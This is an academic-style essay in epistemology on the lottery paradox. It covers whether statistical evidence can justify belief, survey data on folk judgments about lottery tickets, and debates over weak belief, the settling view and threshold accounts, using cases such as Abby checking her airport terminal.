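In *Belief, Credence, and Norms*, Buchak argues that we cannot reduce a rational person's beliefs to her credences. In one of her cases, which Shearer describes, either Jake or Barbara has committed a crime, and the only evidence is that people in Jake's demographic group are ten times as likely to commit it. It seems reasonable to be about 91% confident (10/11) that Jake did it, but not to believe that he did. Even a much higher ratio would not justify the belief, because that requires evidence connecting Jake himself with the crime. Buchak's explanation is that blaming someone requires believing they are guilty, and that nobody should blame a person on merely statistical evidence. If high credence were enough for rational belief, we could be entitled to blame Jake because of the odds alone.

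A well-known example from the philosophy of law is closer to the lottery. Suppose a video shows 99 of 100 identically dressed prisoners attacking a guard while one stands apart, and nothing else identifies him. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, but many people would refuse to convict any one of them on this evidence. A court that convicted all 100 would certainly punish one innocent man, just as someone who believed that every ticket would lose would certainly be wrong about one.

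Experiments suggest that this reluctance has limits. *Lottery judgments* (Ebert, Smith and Durbach, 2018) describes research by Gary Wells, who found that people in simulated trials were very reluctant to hold a defendant liable on bare statistics, although they often accepted testimony that was no more reliable. In a later study by Wright and colleagues, 30% of mock jurors found a defendant liable when statistics put the probability of liability at 80%, and 63% did when it was 99.9%. *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence* (Krauss, 2022) argues that statistical evidence can be enough even for a criminal conviction.

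Even if Buchak is right about suspects, the same may not be true of tickets, because blame can wrong an innocent person but expecting a ticket to lose wrongs no one. *Statistical Resentment* points out that resentment has a practical side as well as an epistemic one. So if resenting Jake because of the odds is wrong, the fault may lie in the resentment and not in a belief about him.

### Why buy a ticket?

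Staffel raises a more practical objection, which Nagel quotes. If a person could rationally believe that she was going to lose, why would she buy a ticket or keep it?

The objection works only if belief should guide action. Staffel's reasoning seems to be that if it were rational to believe the ticket will lose, it would be rational to throw it away, and since throwing it away is not rational, neither is the belief. The argument from the ticket has as a premise that the belief is rational, and its conclusion is that it is not always rational to act on a rational belief. Anyone who uses Staffel's question to reject that premise is assuming that belief should guide action, which is the claim in dispute.

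Nagel notes two possible explanations for keeping a ticket. The holder may not believe outright that it will lose, or she may decide based on her degree of confidence, calculating that the ticket is worth keeping. The second explanation is compatible with her believing that it will lose.

Buying a ticket is also puzzling for someone who thinks only in terms of credence, because lottery tickets usually cost more than they are worth on average. People may buy them because they enjoy the hope of winning, and they can enjoy it whether they believe that they will lose or only think it very likely.

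Buchak's argument resembles Staffel's. Believing that someone is guilty would normally justify blaming them. Buchak observes that blame would be wrong in this case and concludes that the belief would be wrong too. But someone who doubts that rational belief always justifies acting on it can equally doubt that it always justifies blame.

Staffel adds that the ticket holder can rationally think she might win, which seems inconsistent with believing that she will lose. This argument does not involve action, so it does not rely on the same assumption. However, a traveller can say that her flight leaves from Terminal 7 and then admit that she might be misremembering, without seeming to take back what she said.

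### Everyday beliefs that rest on odds

Those who think the holder's belief is rational can point out that people believe many other things without being certain of them. Kyburg compared the claim that a ticket will lose with the claim that the sun will rise tomorrow. According to Nagel, he thought that the only reason to accept such claims was their probability. If a small chance of error were a reason not to accept that the ticket will lose, it would also be a reason not to accept that the sun will rise, which would be unreasonably sceptical.

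Nagel replies that probability may not be the only support for the belief that the sun will rise. People may know that it will rise without inferring this from anything, even if they cannot give a good argument for it when challenged. Smith can also distinguish this belief from the belief that ticket 5472 will lose, since a morning without a sunrise would be highly abnormal and a win for the ticket would not.

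Shearer develops a suggestion by David Christensen into an example that is harder to dismiss. Mary says she is driving to New York for the weekend, and on Saturday her friend believes she is there. If she is there, no truck hit her on the way, so he can hardly believe she is in New York while having no view about whether a truck hit her. But his only evidence about the truck is that such accidents are rare. If odds alone can never justify a belief, it seems he should not believe that Mary is in New York.

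One might object that he believes it because Mary told him her plans, and that he never thought about trucks. Shearer answers that if someone asked him about a truck, it would be odd for him to reply that there was no accident because Mary had said she would be in New York. And if half of all such journeys ended in a crash, he could not rationally believe that she had arrived, whether or not he thought about crashes. This suggests that his belief rests partly on the accident rate. The example is a problem for a complete ban on beliefs based on odds, but less of one for Smith, who can say that a crash departs from the normal course of a journey.

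Jackson explores the idea that some evidence should affect a person's credence more than her beliefs, and she distinguishes evidence that brings the possibility of error to mind from evidence that does not. One could use this distinction to forbid only beliefs based on the first kind of evidence, such as the belief that a lottery ticket will lose. Shearer objects that two of Mary's friends might have the same evidence, but one has just watched a documentary about road safety and thinks of a crash when he hears her plans, while the other doesn't. It seems wrong that this should make it irrational for only the first friend to believe that she arrived.

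Kevin Dorst argues that people constantly form beliefs on statistical evidence. When the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain, for example, it is natural to say "I think it will rain." Dorst takes such remarks to express beliefs, but Nagel doubts that they do, because people often say "I think" to soften a claim.

Silva took a middle position in his 2023 article *Merely Statistical Evidence*. He argues that statistics can justify a belief when they reflect how things are disposed to behave, given their goals or functions. For example, if 999 of every 1,000 kettles from a factory work, a buyer may believe that hers will, because kettles are meant to work. A fair lottery does not have the function of making any particular ticket lose. Silva accepts that merely statistical evidence is not enough in typical lottery cases, so someone can accept many everyday beliefs based on odds while rejecting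 a ticket holder's belief that her ticket will lose.

Douven thinks that high probability usually makes a belief rational, but he too makes an exception for lottery tickets. Telling someone flatly that her ticket will lose suggests that the speaker has inside information. Douven compares forming a belief to leaving a message for one's future self. A woman who believes that her ticket will lose may later forget why and assume that she had learned something about the draw. Nagel doubts that this is a real risk, because people who forget their reasons for a belief usually forget its exact wording too. The ticket holder would probably remember only the general idea that her ticket was a loser, which need not suggest inside information if high probability is enough for belief.

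### What the surveys found

Philosophers have also surveyed the public. In *Winners and Losers in the Folk Epistemology of Lotteries* (2014), Turri and Friedman gave 45 people in the United States a story in which a grocery clerk asks Lois if she wants a lottery ticket. She says she is not going to buy a losing ticket, and the ticket does lose. When asked to choose, 91% said Lois "only believes" this and does not know it, but 80% said she is justified in believing it. In a later experiment, Ellen misses the results but calculates that her chance of winning was one in ten million. This time, 27% said she knows her ticket has lost, and 98% said her belief is justified.

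Ebert and colleagues ran two larger surveys, with a total of 437 valid participants. In the first, Harry has missed the news and recalls that his chance of winning was 1 in 14 million. The second covered lotteries of very different sizes, including an imaginary "universal lottery" with odds of 1 in 10^80. Across all its stories, participants credited Harry with knowledge in 19% of their answers.

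| Story | Belief is justified | Person knows |
|---|---|---|
| Turri and Friedman: Lois refuses a ticket | 80% | 9% |
| Turri and Friedman: Ellen, 1 in 10 million | 98% | 27% |
| Ebert and colleagues: Harry, 1 in 14 million (first survey) | 83% | not asked |
| Ebert and colleagues: Harry, 1 in 10,000 | 82% | 14% |
| Ebert and colleagues: Harry, 1 in 10^80 | 97% | 17% |

Longer odds made people more willing to call Harry's belief justified but had no significant effect on whether they thought it was knowledge. So people do not seem to treat knowledge as justified belief with a higher probability. When Harry had instead seen the winning numbers on the news, 96% called his belief justified.

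Jonathan Sutton, who denies that the belief is justified, suggested that people approve of it only because they confuse "the ticket has lost" with "the ticket has very probably lost". To test this, Ebert and colleagues first asked some participants whether Harry was justified in believing that his ticket had very likely lost, and then whether Jennifer, who shared the ticket, was justified in believing that it had lost. Seeing both questions should have made the difference clear, but 82% of these participants still approved of the belief that the ticket had lost, compared with 84% of those who had not seen the first question. Ebert and Smith had expected a larger drop, because their own students seemed to change their minds when they noticed the difference.

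Nagel doubts that these majorities settle the matter, because participants may have taken "justified" to mean useful or sensible to believe, rather than supported by the evidence. That reading seems quite possible in Lois's case, since her belief saves her the price of a ticket. It is less likely in Harry's case, since he already has his ticket and has no decision to make.

The results make it hard to claim that ordinary people find the belief irrational. They are less of a problem for philosophers who consider the belief irrational for theoretical reasons, since Ebert and colleagues note that these philosophers usually admit their view is counterintuitive. None of the stories described someone who believed her ticket would lose and then refused to sell it. Participants might have judged such a person's belief differently, or doubted that she had it.

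### Why experts disagree

Experts disagree even about which answer is intuitive. Nagel thinks this is because people have more than one way of thinking about chance. In her 2018 example, someone who is asked who the pope is immediately thinks of Francis. She then gives mortality statistics for men of his age, which imply about an 8 in a million chance that he died in the past hour. People who consider this become reluctant to say they know who the pope is, although they have learned almost nothing about him.

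Nagel's explanation is that the statistics make people switch from quick, intuitive thinking to slower reflection. They then look for an explicit argument that the pope is still alive and cannot find one that rules out a very recent death. A story about a lottery ticket encourages this reflection from the start because it includes the odds.

People can also represent probabilities precisely or as a rough gist, in which a tiny risk becomes practically no risk. Relying on the gist can lead to poor decisions. In simulated management games, people were more than twice as likely to pay $500 for insurance against a 25% chance of losing $1,980 as against a 0.2% chance of losing $247,500, though the expected loss is $495 in both cases. But people cannot weigh every remote possibility, as Renzo's choice of train showed, and Nagel thinks that relying on the gist may often make their judgments more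 accurate overall.

She then compares two people who believe that a ticket will lose. The first reasons that 999,999 of the million tickets will lose, so this one will. This looks like a mistake, because such precise reasoning supports only the conclusion that the ticket has a 0.999999 chance of losing. The second believes that the ticket will lose because it is far more likely to lose than to win, which makes it reasonable to expect a loss, and this seems sensible. Readers who imagine the first person will tend to agree with Staffel that the belief is irrational, while those who imagine the second will tend to agree with Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre that it is reasonable.

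If Nagel is right, the holder can rationally believe that her ticket will lose, but perhaps only while she is thinking in rough terms. She needs exact odds to judge the one-cent offer, as she would to decide about insurance. She might then have to give up the belief when she considers the offer, and the argument from the ticket would fail for much the same reason as on Ganson's account. However, Nagel says that people seem to store the gist of a situation alongside its precise details, so the holder may be able to work out that her ticket is worth 50 cents while still believing that it will lose.

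### Swapping tickets

In *Why Are People Reluctant to Exchange Lottery Tickets?* (1996), the psychologists Maya Bar-Hillel and Efrat Neter gave people lottery tickets and then offered to exchange them for others with the same chance of winning, plus a small bonus. Fewer than half accepted, whereas more than 90% accepted a similar exchange of pens. Bar-Hillel and Neter concluded that people refused to exchange their tickets because they expected to regret it if the ticket they had given away won.

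The refusals do not show that people lacked the belief that their tickets would lose. People who regarded this as settled would have seen the bonus as free money and accepted the exchange. But people who went only by the odds would also have accepted, since the new ticket was just as good and came with a bonus. The refusals are therefore equally puzzling whether people were acting on an outright belief or on their credences.

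In *Another Look at Why People Are Reluctant to Exchange Lottery Tickets* (2007), Jane Risen and Thomas Gilovich found that people judged a ticket more likely to win if they had exchanged it than if they had kept it. The effect was stronger when a win by the exchanged ticket would be more upsetting. Risen and Gilovich explain that people imagine this painful outcome, and that imagining it makes it seem more likely. This shows that some people misjudge the odds, but not that they expect to win. Someone can think that the ticket she gave away has a better chance than the one she received and still believe that both will lose.

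Refusing a swap also differs from refusing to sell a ticket for a cent, because the people who refused the swap gave up a bonus and got nothing for it, while the woman who refuses the cent keeps a ticket worth 50 cents. Since people keep tickets even when they could expect to gain by giving them up, keeping a ticket is weak evidence that its owner does not believe it will lose.

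## Weak and unsettled beliefs

Some philosophers now deny that belief requires much conviction. They point out that people say they believe many things they are far from sure of, and conclude that ordinary belief is often too weak to act on. If they are right, it is not puzzling that a woman believes her lottery ticket will lose but refuses to sell it for a cent.

### Belief below one half

In *Belief Is Weak* (2016), John Hawthorne, Daniel Rothschild and Levi Spectre defend the weak belief thesis, on which ordinary belief requires much less confidence or evidence than knowledge, certainty or flat assertion. On this view, someone who thinks that rain is likely needs no further evidence to believe that it will rain.

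Their evidence comes from everyday English. "Mary believes it's raining, but she's not sure" makes sense, which it shouldn't if believing involved being sure. Negation also seems to show that "believe" is a weak verb. "Mary doesn't believe it will rain" normally means that she believes it will stay dry, but "Mary isn't sure it will rain" doesn't mean that she is sure it will stay dry. Linguists call the first pattern neg-raising, and it also occurs with "want" but not with the stronger verb "need". Williamson (2020), in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, opposes the weak belief thesis and considers neg-raising only circumstantial evidence for it. If Mary has no opinion about the weather, she believes neither that it will rain nor that it won't.

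In *Strong knowledge, weak belief?*, Schulz (2021) compares belief with assertion. "My ticket lost, but I don't know that it did" sounds incoherent, while "I believe my ticket lost, but I don't know that it did" sounds fine. We would expect this difference if flatly asserting something requires more than believing it.

Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre go further and claim that a person can believe something she considers more likely false than true. Suppose six horses are running, and the favourite has a 40% chance of winning and each of the others 12%. If someone asks a racegoer which horse she thinks will win, she can sensibly name the favourite, although it will probably lose. As Williamson reports, their rough account is that believing something might require regarding it as significantly more likely than the salient alternatives, and as more likely than some minimum that varies with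 the conversation. If the question is instead whether the favourite will win, the only alternative is that it will lose, which has a 60% chance, so she should say that she thinks it will lose. Jovićević's model of the blue marble gives similar results. Ben Holguín's *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing* (2022) also defends belief in claims with a probability below one half, and connects believing with guessing.

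The ticket holder's belief that she will lose easily passes these tests, since her chance of winning is one in a million. But if a racegoer can believe that a horse with a 40% chance will win, we can infer very little about what someone should do from what she believes. Many philosophers would rather say that the racegoer is only guessing. Bob Beddor's argument against the settling view avoids this dispute, because it works even if belief requires a fairly high credence.

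### Abby's terminal

Abby gets into a taxi to Kennedy Airport. When the driver asks which terminal, she says, "I believe my flight leaves from Terminal 7," but adds that she isn't sure. "Let me check," she tells him. She spends a minute finding the flight in the airline's app, which confirms that she was right.

Her remark is ordinary, and there is no reason to think she is wrong about what she believes. Yet she plainly doesn't regard the question as closed. Beddor takes the settling view to imply that a believer is practically certain of what she believes, meaning that she is disposed to act and reason as if it were certain. Someone who was certain of the terminal would ignore the possibility of a mistake and choose whatever was best if she was right. Abby instead takes the other terminals seriously and spends a minute on a check that is a waste of time if her flight does leave from Terminal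 7.

Suppose Abby would lose fifteen minutes on the airport train by going to the wrong terminal. If her credence in Terminal 7 is *c*, she loses an average of 15 × (1 − *c*) minutes by going straight there without checking. This is more than the minute she spends checking whenever *c* is below 14/15, or about 0.93. With a credence of 0.9, she should check, even though she thinks she is very probably right and would only have to take a short train ride if she were wrong. Her case can't be dismissed as too extreme to show much about belief, though Ross and Schroeder's example of someone who won't bet her life on the strength of steel might be.

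Beddor also found real examples. A reporter asked a State Department spokesman whether a man had checked into a hotel under his own name, and the spokesman said he believed so but would check. A White House press secretary said much the same about measures to save energy. A contributor to a truck forum believed he had identified a part but offered to check "to make 100% sure".

Like Abby, the ticket holder allows that her belief might be false. If Abby's check doesn't show that she lacks a belief about her terminal, it is hard to see why refusing a cent for her ticket should show that the ticket holder lacks a belief about it.

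### Lost and overridden dispositions

Defenders of the settling view could say that Abby changes her mind as she speaks. On this account, she is disposed to treat the question as closed when she says "I believe", but thinking about it makes her lose this disposition, so she no longer has the belief when she says "Let me check". Beddor objects that she could just as well have mentioned checking first: "Let me check. I'm not sure, but I believe it's Terminal 7." She could even have begun by admitting that it might be Terminal 4. In these versions, she is already considering that she might be wrong when she reports her belief, so considering this cannot be what makes her lose it.

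Ross and Schroeder's account seems better able to explain Abby's case, because it allows a disposition to give way while the belief remains. But they attribute this to the stakes of being wrong, which are low for Abby. Unusual circumstances cannot explain it either, since taking a taxi to the airport is ordinary. Beddor insists on a principled account of when the disposition gives way, because otherwise a defender of the settling view could dismiss every counterexample as a special case.

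The most promising account is that the disposition gives way when more evidence is easily available. Abby has her phone in her hand, so it makes sense for her to look before relying on her memory. But she could use the same phone to check that the airline hasn't cancelled her flight, that the airport hasn't closed in the last twenty minutes, and that taxis may still drive there. She relies on all of this without checking.

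A natural answer is that Abby is surer of these things than of her terminal. Beddor replies that she would then have to keep track of how confident she is of each one, but the main argument for the settling view was that beliefs spare people this work. This reply seems too quick, because Abby wouldn't need a list of probabilities in her head if shaky memories came with a feeling of doubt and firm ones did not. Only the shaky ones would then prompt her to check.

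Beddor also objects that some people have unsettled beliefs without thinking that they can get more evidence. For example, Bethany's grandfather tells her that he believes he was in Boston when he heard on the radio about Kennedy's assassination, but he isn't sure. He wants to look for a diary from those years but doesn't know whether one exists. A religious believer may go further and hold that God's existence is purely a matter of faith, which nothing could confirm or refute. She can still say, "I believe God exists, but I'm not sure of it." If she were certain, she might pray more often and say flatly that God exists.

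The grandfather and the religious believer both feel doubt, which could explain these cases as well. But the religious believer's doubt may last all her life. If it always keeps her from treating the question as closed, there is little reason to say she is disposed to treat it as closed.

### Settled for some purposes

A more modest view is that belief settles a question only for certain purposes, such as inquiry. Friedman, for example, holds that people ought not to inquire into a question while they believe an answer to it. But Abby seems to inquire into a question she already believes an answer to when she opens the app, and there is nothing unreasonable about it.

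Friedman could reply that gathering information is not inquiry unless the person also wonders about the answer. "I believe it's Terminal 7, but I wonder whether it is" does sound odd. But Beddor points out that it sounds much less odd with more context, as in "I wonder which terminal it is. I believe it's 7, but I'm not sure." He also asks why Abby would open the app if she weren't curious. The obvious explanation is that she wants to know where her flight leaves from, and being curious about something is plausibly just wanting to know it. Abby differs from the detective in Friedman's example, who questions witnesses only to avoid suspicion, because she isn't trying to convince anyone else.

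Another suggestion is that a believer treats the question as closed in conversation, and so is willing to assert what she believes and let others take it for granted. Abby doesn't treat her question as closed. If the driver started telling her about the kerbside check-in at Terminal 7, she would ask him to wait until she had finished looking. The State Department spokesman likewise declined to say that the man had used his own name, although the question gave him an opportunity to.

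Buchak's argument suggests a restriction to praise and blame, since she holds that someone who rationally believes that a person is guilty may blame them. Beddor replies with the case of Mary, a teacher whose phone is missing from her jacket. One pupil, Steven, says he saw another, Jason, take something from the jacket. Jason has stolen before, but Steven has lied before, and Mary has sometimes left her phone in her car. As she walks out to look there, she tells a colleague that she believes Jason took the phone but that it might be in the car. What she says seems true and reasonable, yet she shouldn't blame Jason until she has looked.

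Beddor thinks it would be premature for Mary to resent Jason, even if she kept her resentment private and didn't report him. Resenting him for stealing her phone would also dispose her to treat him differently, and everyone agrees that she isn't yet entitled to do that. But the case is less convincing than Abby's. Someone who agrees with Buchak can say that Mary has grounds only for a strong suspicion, and that a careful teacher would not claim to believe that a child was a thief before looking in her car.

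Finally, Daniel Greco has suggested that philosophers could treat "belief" as a technical term for whatever state of mind does close questions. Beddor accepts that people may well need such a state. But he imagines a philosopher who claims that desires close questions and who answers obvious counterexamples by saying he is using "desire" in a new sense. Few people would accept this defense. Greco's proposal also changes the subject, since the original question was about what people ordinarily call belief. English already has the words "knowledge" and "certainty" for states that seem better suited to closing a question.

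### What people mean by "I believe"

All of this assumes that Abby means "I believe" literally. Jason Stanley, whom Schulz quotes, thinks that people often use the phrase to show that their support for a claim is weak, not to report a belief. On this interpretation, Abby is hesitantly telling the driver that her flight leaves from Terminal 7.

Nagel reports evidence from linguistics that supports this interpretation. One study found that Americans say "I think" about once every three minutes in unplanned speech. In another, the phrase was the main clause, which would make the speaker's state of mind the point of the sentence, in fewer than 5% of instances. It usually works more like an adverb, and in a third study over 80% of these uses expressed tentativeness. Others marked a rough figure or date, or filled a pause. When a conspiracy theorist says that he thinks President Bush planned the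 attacks of 11 September 2001, people normally take him to have made a false claim about the attacks rather than a true one about his own mind.

The meaning also depends on which word is stressed. "I *think* this lottery ticket will lose" sounds like a cautious remark about the ticket that anyone who knows the odds could make. "*I* think this lottery ticket will lose" contrasts the speaker's opinion with other people's and sounds strange unless she has inside information. Nagel suggests that philosophers who disagree about whether such beliefs are rational may be hearing the sentence with different stress.

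Beddor accepts that Abby is hedging but argues that she is also reporting a belief. Suppose Mimi asks when a party starts and Sara answers, "Frank told me it starts at seven." Sara is reporting what Frank said, and her report helps because Frank probably knows. Likewise, Abby's belief is evidence that her flight leaves from Terminal 7, so reporting it helps the driver. Beddor explains the hedge using the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that listeners expect people to be as informative as they can. If someone says only that she believes something, listeners infer that she isn't certain of it. This explanation works only if believing is weaker than being certain. Listeners don't draw the inference when the topic is a person's opinions. Someone asked about her politics can say that she believes capitalism is better than socialism without suggesting any doubt.

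Stronger evidence comes from what people say about others. A friend could explain that Abby wants to check because she believes her flight leaves from Terminal 7 but isn't sure. Beddor found a similar case in a newspaper report about a pensioner who believed, but wasn't sure, that he had missed a call from a health centre.

Nagel thinks that even these reports can mislead. If someone asks who Louise was with last night, and the answer is "Henry thinks she was with Bill", the speaker is mainly passing on tentative information about Louise. But Abby's friend is explaining why Abby opened the app, so what Abby thinks matters. Nagel's figures are a good reason to distrust examples that begin with "I think", but Beddor can make his case without such examples.

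Another objection is that the friend could just as well have said that Abby is *inclined* to believe it's Terminal 7. If both descriptions are acceptable, perhaps neither shows much about belief. Beddor compares this to the word "tall". If Timmy is slightly above the average height for his age, one person may call him tall and another may say he isn't tall but is close. Linguists try to account for both remarks, and many conclude that the standard for being tall varies with the conversation. Beddor thinks a theory of belief should likewise explain both descriptions of Abby.

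Sarah Moss has proposed that such reports are false but close enough to the truth to be useful, like saying "It's three o'clock" when it is a minute past. On her view, "Abby believes it's Terminal 7" literally means that Abby is certain, but people say it when she is nearly certain. However, loose talk stops being acceptable when the speaker points out that it is false. "It's three o'clock, but really it's a minute past" sounds wrong. If believing meant being certain, "She believes it, but she isn't sure" should sound wrong for the same reason, but it sounds natural. Beddor credits this reply to Rothschild. Williamson also rejects the loose-speech theory because of such sentences, although he thinks that belief is often strong.

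### The defence of strong belief

Williamson's own explanation is that "believe", like "tall", has different standards in different conversations. In "It's good, but it's not great", the contrast with "great" lowers the standard for "good". Similarly, when someone says that Abby believes something but isn't sure of it, the contrast with "sure" lowers the standard for "believe". In other conversations, the standard is much higher. A preacher who says "You've got to believe that Jesus can save you" is asking his congregation to do more than consider it likely. If "believe" always contrasted with "be sure", he would seem to hint that they shouldn't be too sure.

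English also has a phrase for strong belief, "fully believe". It sounds contradictory to say that a man thinks Spurs will win but doesn't believe they will, which suggests that "think" and "believe" don't stand for a weak and a strong state. But we can say without contradiction that he thinks they will win but doesn't *fully* believe it. Williamson argues that if philosophers have had full belief in mind, they did not invent it. He adds that scores of English-speaking philosophers examined the definition of knowledge as justified true belief after Edmund Gettier's 1963 article on it. A detailed survey of their work records complaints that belief was too strong a requirement for knowledge, but none that it was too weak.

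Williamson also doubts that weak beliefs would be worth talking about. Suppose a woman's credence in rain falls from 0.51 to 0.49. If belief only requires thinking something more likely than not, she has gone from believing that it will rain to believing that it won't, yet she has almost no reason to change her plans. "Think" and "know" are the most common words for states of mind in English, so one would expect "think" to stand for a state that affects people's actions more than this.

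He proposes that people say someone believes something if she is similar enough to a typical believer, who probably knows what she believes. But a question such as "Which team does she think will win the league?" makes them compare the possible answers and choose the best match, even if it is a poor one. Suppose a fan gives Liverpool a better chance than any other team, but less than one half. She counts as thinking that Liverpool will win when the question is which team she thinks will win, but as thinking that they won't when the question is simply whether she thinks Liverpool will win.

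This is a plausible account of the racegoer, but Abby's case is still a problem for the settling view. Nobody asked her to choose from a list of terminals she considered unlikely, and she may well be 90% confident. If Williamson is right, "Abby believes it's Terminal 7" is true by a low standard, so some ordinary beliefs leave questions open, as Beddor says. The settling view would then be a theory of full belief only.

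Weatherson would not count this against his view, since he is describing the state of mind involved in knowing. A television pundit who says "I think Tranmere will win" may mean only that Tranmere has a slightly better chance than any other team. The pundit couldn't reasonably take Tranmere's victory for granted when making plans, so for Weatherson the remark does not express a belief in his sense.

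He also argues that weak belief would undermine a principle that philosophers of action generally accept. Mark Schroeder's version concerns a man called Zach, who intends to do one thing and believes that he must do another in order to do it. If Zach thinks clearly about this and still doesn't intend to take the necessary step, something is wrong with him. But suppose Zach intends to reach a village by nightfall, and his best guess, with a credence of 0.4, is that the only way there is over a certain bridge. He doesn't need to intend to cross the bridge, and it would be sensible to look at a map first. So if a best guess is a belief, the principle is false.

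The same conflict arises with Abby, who intends to catch her flight and believes that she must go to Terminal 7 to do so. It is quite reasonable for her not to settle on going there until she has checked. Weatherson would conclude that she doesn't really believe it. One could equally conclude that the principle holds for people who are sure of what they must do, and that philosophers said "believes" because their examples involved people without doubts. In the original example, Zach is just as clearly at fault if he is sure. So the argument gives philosophers of action a reason to use a strong notion of belief, but it gives no reason to think that ordinary belief is strong.

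### Defining full belief

Philosophers who need a strong notion of belief should be able to define it. Schulz grants, at least for the sake of argument, that ordinary belief is weak. He then defines full belief, which he calls "outright belief", as the strongest belief state that knowledge implies. People who know something can be more or less firmly convinced of it, but they all share a minimum strength of belief, and anyone whose belief reaches this minimum has a full belief.

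Schulz illustrates the difference with a horse called Morning Star, the clear favourite in the Kentucky Derby. A man may believe that Morning Star will win when her chances are only about 50%. Once he has seen her win, he still believes it, but he is now entitled to a much stronger state, full belief. People express full belief when they assert something flatly, so someone who says "My ticket lost" invites the question "How do you know?" They also use what they fully believe as premises when deciding what to do. The ticket holder may weakly believe that she will lose, but since she doesn't know it, she shouldn't fully believe it, and so she shouldn't throw her ticket away.

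Beddor's complaint about changing the subject has less force here, because Schulz qualifies the ordinary word "belief" instead of giving it a new meaning. He compares "outright belief" with "fast run", since every fast run is still a run. But he gives up the claim that belief as such closes questions.

Aidan McGlynn objects that the distinction is hard to apply. He seems to believe fully that nobody stole his car last night, but he is no more confident of this than he might be that a lottery ticket lost. Schulz answers that people can know where their cars are but can't know from the odds that a ticket has lost, so the belief about the car must be better in some respect. Perhaps it couldn't easily have been false, or a theft would be abnormal in a way that a winning ticket is not. Schulz doesn't decide between these explanations, so his definition is only as clear as our sense of what people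 know.

Rothschild tests the link between full belief and knowledge using the sentence "I don't know Peter will come, but I fully believe it." He thinks a rational person could say this, which suggests that full belief doesn't aim at knowledge. Williamson replies that someone who fully believed both halves could combine them and conclude, "Peter will come, but I don't know that he will." It is hard to see how anyone could rationally conclude that. But the reply relies on conjunction closure, so it won't persuade philosophers who gave up that principle because of the lottery paradox.

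Silva raises a different problem for Schulz. John Turri has argued that people can know things through unreliable abilities. If so, knowledge can be weak, and the minimum that all knowledge shares may be too weak for Schulz's purposes. Silva also mentions that Jeremy Goodman, in *The Myth of Full Belief* (2023), criticises attempts to construct such a notion.

Silva thinks that "convinced" is an ordinary word for a state between merely thinking something and being certain of it. In his example, one horse has a 52% chance of winning a race and its two rivals have 24% each. Someone can rationally think that the first horse will win, but can't rationally be convinced of it. Silva is convinced that nobody has stolen his bicycle from the basement of his building, but he isn't certain, because all kinds of people can get in. "Convinced" also lacks the neg-raising of "think", since "You're not convinced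 that she's home" doesn't suggest that you are convinced she is out. Abby could therefore say that she believes her flight leaves from Terminal 7 but isn't convinced. A philosopher who wants a familiar state that closes questions without requiring certainty might do better to choose conviction than belief.

### Whether masking explains Abby's check

Silva's idea that a disposition can persist without showing might help the settling view. Abby's doubt may mask her disposition to rely on Terminal 7, as bubble wrap masks a vase's fragility. She would then still have the belief even though she checks.

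Beddor's challenge was to say when this happens. Silva's account suggests an answer, because he measures a disposition by how a person would behave across many situations. In his example, Sam looks in his wallet and sees only ten euros. Sam's mother might ask to borrow five euros, a shopkeeper might ask him for nine, or a juggler might ask whether he has any money. In nearly all such situations, Sam would say that he has only ten euros, act accordingly or reason from that premise. Silva takes this to be at least part of what it is for Sam to believe it. He counts only situations in which Sam considers the matter relevant, Sam's mind works as it does now, and his evidence seems to him at least as good as it does now. The greater the share of these situations in which Sam relies on the belief, the stronger his reliance.

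Whether Abby's doubt is masking her usual disposition then depends on how she would behave at other times. Suppose she flies from Terminal 7 every Friday and would normally say so without a thought, but she missed a plane last week and is checking everything today. She would rely on her memory in most situations, so it is reasonable to say that her nerves are masking her usual disposition.

But it is more natural to imagine that Abby, in Beddor's case, has only a vague memory of her booking and would be unsure whoever asked her. If her mother asked where to meet her, or a friend offered to bring a forgotten bag to the airport, she would say she believed it was Terminal 7 and look it up. If her phone were dead, she would go to Terminal 7, but so would anyone who thought it merely the most likely terminal. Just as a vase that didn't break in any of the usual situations would not be fragile,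 an Abby who nearly always checks has no hidden disposition to treat the question as closed. Masking therefore explains some cautious believers but not the ordinary ones Beddor relies on.

Silva can still count Abby as a believer, because he doesn't require every belief to be strong. He treats thinking, being convinced and being certain as increasing degrees of reliance, and favours identifying belief with the general attitude of taking something to be true, which all three involve. Abby could then believe that her flight leaves from Terminal 7 while relying on this only weakly. But a belief she seldom relies on does not settle the question, so Silva concedes Beddor's main point if he defends her belief this way.

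It is also unclear what such weak reliance would amount to for the horse with a 52% chance. A sensible racegoer who thinks it will win wouldn't plan on its winning or use its victory as a premise in her reasoning. She seems to be in much the same position as the lottery player who, according to Silva, doesn't believe he will lose, though she is far less confident. Perhaps the difference is that she will at least name a winner when asked.

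### A lifeline for the threshold view

Beddor thinks unsettled beliefs remove one of the main objections to the threshold view. Buchak and others argue that no credence below 1 is enough to close a question. Mary could be 99% confident that Jason took her phone, and it could still be wise for her to look in her car before accusing him. If beliefs close questions and high credences don't, a belief cannot be a high credence. But if ordinary beliefs also leave questions open, this difference disappears. Mary can reasonably hold back from acting on her belief, just as she can with her credence.

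After answering this objection, Beddor finds several advantages in the threshold view. It is simple, and it explains why nobody can believe something while being completely certain that it is false. And if the threshold varies with the conversation, as the standard for "tall" does, Abby's credence of 0.9 can count as a belief in one conversation and only as an inclination to believe in another.

An old objection is that any particular threshold for belief would be arbitrary, since it is hard to see why a credence of 0.889 should amount to belief when 0.888 does not. Some philosophers answer that the threshold is where a person becomes willing to act as if she were certain. Beddor cannot say this, because Abby believes without being willing to act that way. He accepts instead that nothing important happens at the threshold. A second Abby, slightly less confident, might not quite believe that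 her flight leaves from Terminal 7. Both women would still take the other terminals seriously, avoid saying flatly that it is Terminal 7, and check the app, and either would be unreasonable not to. Beddor suggests that the difference between believing something and not believing it may matter much less than philosophers have supposed.

This also affects the lottery and preface paradoxes. Beddor suspects that conjunction closure appeals to people because they confuse belief with a state that does close questions, such as knowledge or certainty. If Abby is equally unsure of her terminal, departure time and seat number, it is no surprise that she may have a belief about each but doubt that all three are right.

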